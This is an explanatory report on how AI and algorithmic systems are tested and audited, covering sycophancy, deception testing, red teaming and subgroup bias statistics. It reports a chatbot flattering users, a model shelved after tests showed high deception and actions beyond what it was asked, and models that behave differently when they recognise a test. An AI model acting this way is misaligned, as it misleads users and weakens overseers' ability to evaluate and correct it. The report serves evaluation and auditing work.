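Developers of general-purpose models also compete to release first. Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing (cited by Georgetown Law). The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

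None of this proves that haste caused the sycophancy failure. Without a check for sycophancy, another month of testing could easily have produced more good results. Pressure seems more likely to matter when developers are deciding whether to release a model, the test results look fine, and the only reason to wait is a tester's hunch. It may also affect which releases get close attention. OpenAI had expected this release to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance.

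### Was the failure really unforeseeable?

OpenAI concluded that "we can't predict every issue". That is true, but sycophancy is a poor example. The company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk. Georgetown Law also points to 2023 research by Anthropic on preference models, which predict which answers people will like. These models often rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a more accurate one. Anyone who had read that research had reason to worry about training on thumbs-up ratings. Test sets for sycophancy were also publicly available.

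Developers could know that chatbots can flatter people without knowing that this update would make the problem worse. The Anthropic research also dealt with common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains, and a test built on those might not have caught a chatbot encouraging someone's anger. What OpenAI's staff knew before 25 April is still one of Georgetown Law's open questions. Even so, OpenAI had a written rule that its models must not flatter people, and it released the update without measuring whether they did.

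Some public agencies have even less excuse for being surprised, because they did not test their models for bias, and it takes no special foresight to ask whether a fraud model treats some groups worse than others. Rotterdam used a model to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The city told journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

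Amsterdam checked its welfare model for bias before using it on anyone. The city ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had human experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. This fairly ordinary test exposed the bias before it could affect anyone, though the repaired version later had other problems.

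Wu's 13 hours of silence are a much better candidate for an unforeseeable failure. To predict them, someone would have had to guess that the assistant would choose that particular file name for its notes. A careful engineer might still have stopped the assistant from writing to any reserved file, as Wu has since done. So a developer may be able to block a whole class of failures even when it is practically impossible to predict a specific one in detail.

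### Failures that tests did catch

Published failures are a biased sample because when a test catches a problem, engineers usually fix it and outsiders never hear about it. One team that spoke to Holstein and colleagues found that its image captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses. A developer credited a carefully built test set with catching the error, and the team traced it to an imbalance in its training images.

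A much bigger example came in September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

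This is good evidence that tests can stop a release, even of a flagship model in a competitive market. It also marks a change at OpenAI, which said in its account of the GPT-4o mistake that it had used its deception evaluations more to track progress than to block launches.

But OpenAI was already looking for deception. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released earlier that month, has sections on deceiving users and on obeying restrictions. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra therefore shows that a developer can find and act on a failure mode it has named, but we can learn little from it about failure modes that nobody has named.

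### Widening the search

Structured hazard analysis is meant to make a team ask questions it wouldn't otherwise think of. In one version, developed for chemical plants, the team goes through the design pipe by pipe with a list of guide words such as "more", "less", "none" and "reverse". For each word, the team asks what would happen and how anyone would notice.

Applying the word "more" to the thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update means asking what happens if the signal has more influence than the engineers planned. The model gives people whatever they approve of, including agreement. Nobody would notice the problem from the thumbs-up ratings, because they would improve. The engineers might have noticed that a check was missing in a meeting of an hour or two, though this is easy to say afterwards.

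The method works best when a system has a complete list of parts with known functions. A benefits agency could draw up such a list for a fraud model with 15 inputs. No such list exists for a general-purpose language model, and new abilities can appear with each generation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because of this sort of complexity. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing the reinforcement learning of their most advanced models, but it treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

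In red teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and their ingenuity can turn up problems that aren't on the developer's list. Wu tried a version with 16 ways of sabotaging the assistant. Ten replayed known incidents and six probed suspected blind spots. The six led to new guards, after which the system handled all 16. That final score mostly reflects the repairs, so the useful result was the gaps exposed by the first run.

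Red teams also tend to think like attackers, but many failures happen without an attack. The people GPT-4o flattered weren't trying to break it. In 2025, OpenAI also reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, so a routine personality update might not have qualified. To find this sort of failure, a team could ask some testers to play ordinary users who are lonely, ill or badly informed.

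Language models can now play those users too. The GPT-6 Astra system card covers mental health tests with simulated adversarial users, a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding work, and evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Simulated users are cheap and can hold many more long conversations than a human team could. That helps cover inputs nobody thought to try, but other kinds of failure will still go unnoticed if the grader checks only for wrong doses.

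An open-ended review might find kinds of failure that developers did not think to test for. The automated audit in OpenAI's deployment simulation picked out "calculator hacking" without a test for it, although only in hindsight. Wu set up a daily job in which a language model criticised the previous day's output. It found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in the job itself. It also reported that a text had been cut short, when the fault lay in how the job had sampled it. A language model used as a reviewer can share the weaknesses of the system it reviews, so it needs testing too.

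Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which limits what any of these methods can find. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to say that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Developers can also reduce the harm from failures they haven't predicted. Wu divides nearly every incident into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the problem, and a concealer that hides it. In one case, the trigger was a malformed character in text from the web. It caused an error, and a badly written logging function put the error message where the assistant expected to find notes. The language model then wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest.

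The web could supply countless other malformed characters, so fixing that one would have achieved little. Wu's most important repair was to the amplifier. One added instruction now sends error messages, including those from errors nobody has thought of yet, to a channel separate from the text that the language model reads.

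## How many groups can be checked, and how small can they be?

Amsterdam found the bias in its welfare model by comparing citizens with non-citizens, and people of Western nationality with everyone else. Simple comparisons like these can miss a lot. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that selects every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. With 100 applicants of each kind, the results look like this:

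| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants selected | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants selected | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A classifier can reject every Black woman and every white man and still have a selection rate of 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. The impact ratio is then 1 for both sex and race. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit one side. The example is artificial, but they found similar disparities when they applied standard methods to real data.

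An auditor who checks all four combinations will catch this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 2^10 = 1,024 full combinations. An auditor will also want to check broader groups such as "women over 60", which specifies only two of the ten characteristics. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) counts both kinds of group by letting each characteristic be yes, no or open. That gives 3^10 = 59,049 possibilities, or 59,048 after excluding the one that leaves every characteristic open and so describes the whole population.

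Many characteristics have more than two values. For a European audit, *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines three yes-or-no characteristics with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, giving 2,592 full combinations before adding age.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a system gets 5% of cases wrong in one group and 10% in another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (statisticians call this 80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

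n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle factor measures how much the error counts vary by chance. The last factor is the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

An auditor who makes 59,048 comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect about 2,950 of them even if the system performs equally well for every group. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which makes each test stricter and raises the critical value above 1.96.

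| Comparisons | Value that replaces 1.96 | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 430 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 730 |
| 1,024 | 4.06 | 1,300 |
| 59,048 | 4.92 | 1,800 |

Making 59,048 comparisons instead of one requires only about four times as many people per group. Němeček and colleagues prove a similar result for their own measure of bias. Going from 10 characteristics to 20 raises the number of subgroups from 59,048 to about 3.5 billion, but their formula requires a sample only about 80% larger.

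Finding 1,800 people in a small subgroup is much harder. If every characteristic splits the population in half, each one added to a subgroup's definition doubles the number of records the auditor needs.

| Characteristics that define the subgroup | Share of the population | Records needed to find 1,800 members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 7,200 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 57,600 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1.8 million |

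Few characteristics split people evenly. If 10% of applicants have a disability, 10% belong to an ethnic minority and 20% are over 60, and these characteristics are unrelated, then one applicant in 500 has all three. Finding 1,800 such applicants would take 900,000 applications.

Some error rates are also calculated from only part of a group. In the earlier hiring example, the tool rejected 40% of the suited applicants in group B, but only 80 of the group's 200 applicants were suited. If the same share of applicants were suited, an auditor would need about 1,075 applicants from group B to have 430 suited ones.

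The more reassuring mathematical results can leave very small groups unprotected. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's disparity by the group's share of the population and limit the product. They argue that some such allowance is necessary because nobody can estimate disparities accurately in tiny groups. But Himmelreich and colleagues point out that if the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has essentially no protection. Suppose a model is right about 85% of all people but only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of them. The disparity is 0.7 and the product is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, so the model passes. If the developer collects more records from that group and its share of the data rises to 2%, the product becomes 0.014 and the same model fails, which gives a developer who wants to pass a reason not to collect the data.

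### The resolution limit

In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) uses "resolution limit" for the smallest disparity that an audit can tell apart from chance in a group of a given size. Some groups are so small that an audit could not tell even the worst possible treatment apart from chance.

Suppose an employer rejects 90% of all applicants, including all 20 who are deaf. If the employer treated deaf applicants like everyone else, the chance of rejecting all 20 would be 0.9^20, or about 12%, which is suspicious but far from conclusive. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate that at this overall rejection rate, a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members for the disparity to be statistically significant. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, the chance of rejecting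 all 35 would be 0.9^35, or about 2.5%, the usual cut-off in each direction when a test looks for gaps in both.

Smaller groups can be checked when the bad outcome is less common. If the employer rejects half of all applicants, nine rejections in a group of ten are enough to stand out from chance, and if it rejects 30%, six are enough. If a fraud model flags 10% of claimants, four or more flags in a group of ten would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Small groups are therefore hardest to check in competitive hiring, where nearly everyone is rejected.

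A fixed threshold such as the four-fifths rule doesn't account for chance variation in small groups. If a tool selects half of all applicants and treats everyone alike, it will select three or fewer members of a group of ten about 17% of the time. That gives an impact ratio of 0.6 or less, well below the rule's threshold of 0.8. In an audit of 100 such groups, about 17 would fall below the threshold by chance.

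Ferrara and colleagues randomly divided COMPAS, a well-known set of records about criminal defendants, into training and test sets 20 times. In each run, they checked whether the selection rates of various subgroups differed from everyone else's by more than 10 percentage points. By this threshold, one small subgroup was treated unfairly in roughly half of the runs, but a test that accounted for the subgroup's size found insufficient evidence of unfairness in every run. The threshold also missed a disparity in census data on income. The difference was less than 10 points, but the subgroup was large enough for the size-adjusted test to detect it.

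The same noise can mislead developers who train a model to be fair. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes focusing training on the "significant excess", the part of a disparity that chance can't plausibly explain. If the measured gap is 20 percentage points, the excess is 5 points when the plausible range is 5 to 35, and zero when the range is −10 to 50.

The problem is common in the paper's datasets. One experiment divided 4,522 people, a tenth of the census data, into 228 subgroups averaging about 20 members. Even the dataset with the largest subgroups, with 25,000 people in training, averaged only 352 per subgroup. In a German credit dataset with 500 people in training, almost no disparity was large enough to be statistically certain. Correcting the disparities anyway raised the model's prediction error (log loss) from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is what a model would score by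 answering "50%" every time.

Ignoring uncertain disparities avoids that damage, but some may be real. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that its method can leave a real disparity in a small group uncorrected.

### Large gaps with little evidence

Small groups also tend to produce the most extreme results. Two wrong answers out of four make a 50% error rate, which can happen by chance even when the group's true rate is much lower. A group of 4,000 would hardly ever show so large a gap by chance. If an auditor ranks groups by the size of their disparity, many of those at the top may be there because they are small.

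*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an audit procedure on computer-generated patients across 16 diseases. The audit covered 15 characteristics, such as race, income and housing, and three pairs of characteristics. It measured disparity as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate (the share of ill patients the model flags) or the false positive rate.

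The three pairs had the largest disparities. The average gap for race combined with insurance was 70 percentage points. But the smallest subgroups in these pairs had only 30 to 45 patients. The researchers had not planned to test these gaps for significance, and they reported them without claiming them as findings.

The researchers also calculated the smallest gap that the audit could reliably detect for each characteristic. They put the number of ill patients in the smallest group into the sample-size formula and solved for the gap.

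| Characteristic | Average gap | Ill patients in the smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance | 70 points | 3 | 102 points | not tested |
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 |
| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 |

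The smallest subgroup by race and insurance was too small to judge, because a gap would have had to reach 102 points to be detected, which is impossible. The gap by food security was smaller than the gap by race, but the evidence for it was stronger because the groups were larger. The age result is the easiest to misread, because an audit that reported only "no significant disparity by age" would sound reassuring even though it could easily have missed a gap of 30 points. Roy and colleagues write that such an audit "cannot distinguish absence of disparity from absence of resolution".

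The study's estimates of the smallest detectable gap seem conservative. For neighbourhood deprivation, the average gap was 54 points, below the estimated minimum of 67, yet the gap was significant for all 16 diseases. This may be because the two groups with the widest gap need not include the smallest group. The patients are synthetic, so the results show how audits work but can't be used to measure bias in real hospitals.

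Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, found the same pattern in real intensive-care records. The study used a different measure, the gap between two models' ability to predict which patients would die, weighted by the subgroup's death rate. It tested the models on about 50,000 patients, using 158 groups and subgroups chosen in advance. Of the groups defined by one characteristic, 75% were large enough for a reliable comparison, compared with 31.3% of those defined by two characteristics and none of those defined by three.

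The highest score went to heart patients aged 80 or over, a subgroup with 581 members that was still too small by the study's own standard. Adu Bonsu compared the ranking of subgroups with one based on a separate set of patients and found almost no correlation (0.03). The second ranking used only the difference between the models, so some mismatch was likely, but a correlation that low suggests the order was mostly noise. In simulations of subgroups with 25 patients and no true difference between the models, the procedure reported a difference 60.6% of the time. A significant result in a very small group can therefore be as misleading as a large gap.

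### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

An auditor with plenty of data still has to find the subgroup with the worst disparity. With ten characteristics, a computer can check all 59,048 subgroups. With 30, there are about 206 trillion, so the auditor needs a way to find the worst one without checking them all.

Kearns and colleagues showed that this search is equivalent to a known problem in machine learning. If a tool selects half of all applicants, but only 20% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of them, it must select 57.5% of everyone else. The rule "rejected if in the subgroup, selected if not" then correctly predicts the tool's decisions for 80% of the subgroup and 57.5% of the rest, or 62% of all applicants, compared with 50% for a coin toss. So a badly treated subgroup provides a rule that predicts the tool's decisions better than chance.

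Conversely, if a rule based only on protected characteristics predicts the decisions better than chance, either the people it picks out or the people it leaves out are being treated unequally. An algorithm for finding such rules can therefore be used to find unfairly treated subgroups, and vice versa.

Computer scientists call the task of finding such a rule weak agnostic learning. "Weak" means the rule only has to beat chance by some margin, and "agnostic" means there may be no perfect rule. Earlier research had shown that this task is hard even for rules as simple as "female and over 60 and disabled", if certain computing problems are as hard as theorists have generally assumed. If so, no algorithm can audit every possible dataset for such subgroups in a reasonable time as the number of characteristics grows.

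This is a worst-case result. Some datasets would defeat any fast method, but an auditor may never encounter such a dataset. Engineers routinely train accurate models on problems that are just as hard in theory, and the equivalence means they can use the same tools for auditing. Kearns and colleagues used simple, fast regression methods to search for mistreated subgroups in crime data with 18 protected characteristics. The models they trained had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups and still made useful predictions.

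A fast heuristic can miss a subgroup, though, so failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimisation, a technique that can rule out large numbers of subgroups without examining each one. It finds the subgroup with the largest difference on their measure, but the search takes longer. Their measure, like the one Kearns and colleagues use, gives little weight to small subgroups.

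### Groups that nobody recorded

These searches can only combine characteristics recorded in the data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studies groups that aren't recorded. It uses "hidden stratification" for unrecognised types of case within a dataset that can affect how well a model works.

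A radiologist looked through the mistakes of a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The dataset had no labels for drains, so the radiologist labeled the test images by whether they showed one. The model's overall AUC (here, its chance of ranking a collapsed lung above a normal case) was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

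The overall score looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set were already being treated with a drain. The model worked worst for patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. Comparisons by age, sex or ethnicity were not designed to reveal this.

Experts can also list the types of case in advance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall and found that it detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Such a list includes only the types that the experts think of. Reading through a model's errors can reveal others, but the reader has to recognise a pattern, and a rare type may appear only once or twice.

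The team therefore also tried clustering, an automatic method that groups images that produce similar internal signals in the model, and then compares the groups' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster, which would have given a reviewer a strong hint that the errors were related to drains. Clustering helped little on X-rays of arms and legs. For example, the model did much better on images with metal implants, but implants appeared in 26% of the images in one cluster and 29% in the other.

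### How well automated searches work

Researchers have since developed many methods of this kind, usually under the name "error slice discovery". *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding the most coherent set of cases whose average error exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin. The search would be pointless without the coherence requirement because, as Kearns and colleagues remark, anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the set of people it got wrong.

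A group that is coherent in a model's internal signals may mean little to a person. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), many methods return a region of those signals instead of a concept people can understand. An engineer who learns that the model does badly on "cluster 14" still has to look at the images and guess what they have in common.

Clustering by those signals may also fail to reveal a group if the signals barely register what sets it apart. Training teaches a model to ignore details that don't matter for its task, such as small differences in how a scanner took the image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these details can still cause errors.

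*CB-SLICE* (2026) addresses the problem of meaning with a model that first identifies named concepts and then bases its answer on them. The method recovered known failure modes and found new ones. It also distinguishes cases where the model misidentifies a concept from cases where it identifies every concept correctly but the combination is rare. But developers have to train this kind of model to use the method.

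Checking whether a method can recover a known failure mode is a fair test, but it can't show how many unknown ones the method misses. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way of evaluating these methods and no list of true slices to check them against. It also found that repairing a model's performance on one slice improved performance on overlapping slices, so a long list of slices may come from only a few failure modes.

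Any search of a fixed dataset is also limited to the cases in it. With an image generator, a tester can get around this limit by requesting new images. *FailureAtlas* (2025) explores combinations of concepts this way and narrows each failure down to the few details that cause it. But the number of possible prompts is vast, and generating images is slow and expensive.

Sometimes the auditor knows which groups matter but has no record of who belongs to them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, estimate missing characteristics, such as a patient's age band or the image quality, from the medical image itself. They use a small set of images with known characteristics to work out how far to trust each estimate.

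They then gave the estimated groups to five training methods meant to help the worst-served group, using images of eyes, skin and chests. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose by between 1 and 18 percentage points in 14 of the 15 combinations of training method and image type. In the remaining combination, which used chest X-rays, it fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. Accuracy averaged across the diagnoses fell in four of the 15. The method for estimating groups mostly handles one characteristic at a time and leaves out very small groups, because combinations of characteristics quickly become too sparse to measure. Estimating a missing characteristic can help an auditor identify who is in a group, but the group may still be too small to measure.

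### Reporting on groups too small to judge

When there is too little evidence to tell whether a system is good enough for every group, the verdict depends on what is presumed at the start. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who presumes that the system is good enough for every group until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist", who presumes that it isn't good enough for some group until the data show that it is good enough for all of them. The table applies both presumptions to single groups, with a required accuracy of 85%.

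| People in the group | Measured accuracy | Plausible range | Optimist's verdict | Pessimist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% | Pass | Pass |
| 1,000 | 80% | 78% to 82% | Fail | Fail |
| 30 | 90% | 81% to 99% | Pass | Fail |
| 30 | 80% | 68% to 92% | Pass | Fail |

For the group of 30, neither rule's verdict changes if the measured accuracy is 90% instead of 80%. The optimist's rule can reward a developer for not collecting data, although Himmelreich and colleagues didn't see that effect when they tested the rule on existing datasets. The pessimist's rule gives developers a reason to collect more data. But if an auditor applies it to all 59,048 groups and subgroups, practically every system will fail, because some subgroup will always have only three people.

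An auditor can avoid both problems by using a third verdict, "too few people to judge", wherever the two rules disagree. The report should list these groups by name. If it leaves them out, readers will probably assume they passed.

The auditor should give each result with the number of people it is based on, its plausible range and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. Roy and colleagues publish similar figures with every gap. For a false negative rate, only the people in the group who truly had the outcome count, and they can be far fewer than the whole group. The auditor should also state how many groups and measures they tried. Ferrara and colleagues warn that an auditor who can choose among many measures of fairness may publish only the flattering ones.

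If a group has no errors, the usual formula gives a plausible range of zero width, so the auditor should use the rule of three instead.

For subgroups with few patients, Adu Bonsu recommends testing on more patients, using statistical methods suited to small samples, or applying shrinkage. Shrinkage moves a small group's result towards the average of related groups, with smaller groups moved further. This makes the estimate steadier but assumes that the small group resembles the others, which is what the audit is supposed to check.

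Combining data from several sites can also make a group large enough to check, though it may hide differences between the sites. Adu Bonsu's scores for disagreement between the models ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals.

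## How can a system pass a bias test and still disadvantage a group?

Bias tests miss some disparities even when every group has thousands of members and the arithmetic is correct. The result also depends on which decisions the auditor counts and what the auditor compares them with.

### Adding jobs together

Suppose an employer uses one screening tool for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 1,000 people from each of two groups apply.

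| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 0.5 |
| Finance job | 160 of 800 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 1.0 |

For each job, the tool selects group B at half the rate of group A, yet overall it selects 28% of both. The overall rates match because most of group B applied for the warehouse job, where the tool selects a much larger share of applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An auditor who sees only the overall rates will report a perfect impact ratio.

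Disparities in opposite directions can also cancel out, as in fairness gerrymandering. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

The researchers looked for disparities hidden in this way in records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then labels each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". The researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because positions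 receive an average of 2,404 applications each, and managers are unlikely to reconsider applicants with that label.

They defined a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They also corrected for the number of positions tested, limiting the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%.

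| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 17.6% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 10.62% | 5.32% | 0.80% | 0.46% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

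Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8. Averaging across positions gives lower ratios, such as 0.84 for Black applicants, but these also pass. Yet even after the correction, about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact on Black people. For Black women the share was 43.84%, though that figure comes from a stricter comparison with the most-selected combination of race and sex.

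In the paper, the 26% and 15% are shares of applications, though the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives them as shares of applicants. The share of applicants who sent at least one application to such a position was higher, at 30.70% for Black applicants and 18.53% for Asian applicants.

If those positions had recommended everyone at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Grouping the positions into broad occupations did not reveal most of this adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 16.7% of the individual positions had adverse impact after the correction.

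The vendor tries to remove bias from each model it builds, and its researchers had earlier published an analysis that found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. But that analysis pooled all the applications, while US guidelines call for assessing each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues therefore call the pooled method improper, or at least incomplete. An example in the official guidance on New York City's bias-audit law nevertheless appears to use it.

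None of this proves that an employer broke the law. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but the researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well and could not tell whether a less discriminatory tool would have served the employers equally well. The results also come from one vendor with an unusual, game-based product.

### Balanced hires, unbalanced shortlists

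Hiring usually takes several steps, and impact ratios multiply from one step to the next. If an agency shortlists women at 0.75 times the rate of men, and employers then hire shortlisted women at 1.33 times the rate of shortlisted men, the overall ratio is about 1. An auditor who checks only the hires will miss the disadvantage to women at the shortlisting step. Two steps can also pass the four-fifths rule separately, with ratios of 0.85 each, but fail it together with an overall ratio of 0.72.

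*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) follows candidates through the selection process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's request into search terms, searches the commercial platform TalentClue and picks a shortlist from the results. The employer makes the final choice. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between September 2017 and September 2022.

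Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so their hiring rate was about 0.93 times that of men (the impact ratio). The difference was not statistically significant, but the results for shortlisting were different.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
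| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for the lowest-paid and part-time work, but worse for jobs that paid more or were full-time. In real estate and architecture, they made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In fifteen of the twenty sectors, women's share did not change significantly between matching and shortlisting, and in healthcare it rose.

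The hiring and shortlisting figures are not fully comparable. The hiring figure combines all types of job, which partly explains why differences between groups don't appear in it. It may also be less reliable, because Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions.

The cause of the shortlisting gap is unknown. It might come from the candidates in the pool, the platform's search or the analysts' choices. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records when they do. The vendor did not disclose how its matching works, and the data contained nothing on qualifications, skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell therefore reports the gaps as differences in outcome, without attributing them to any one part of the process.

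Five-year totals can also hide changes over time. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Both rates roughly halved over that period, which alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position seems to have improved as well.

An impact ratio compares groups' selection rates, so it leaves out people who never enter the process. A group with no candidates has no selection rate to compare. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the agency's records contain almost none of them. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have dropped their records while preparing the data.

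### A biased yardstick

Even an auditor who checks every job and every step needs a record of what the right decision would have been, and that record can be biased too. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra help, such as more attention from nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The health system automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

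The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost was a convenient substitute for health needs because sicker people's care tends to cost more and insurers keep detailed records of costs. The scores were fair when judged by cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

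Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker.

Both comparisons are correct. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how much care Black patients need. This one did, even though its developer had excluded race from the inputs.

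To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers separately tested replacing cost with a closer measure of need, which had a smaller effect. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) incorrectly attributes the simulation's result to that change.

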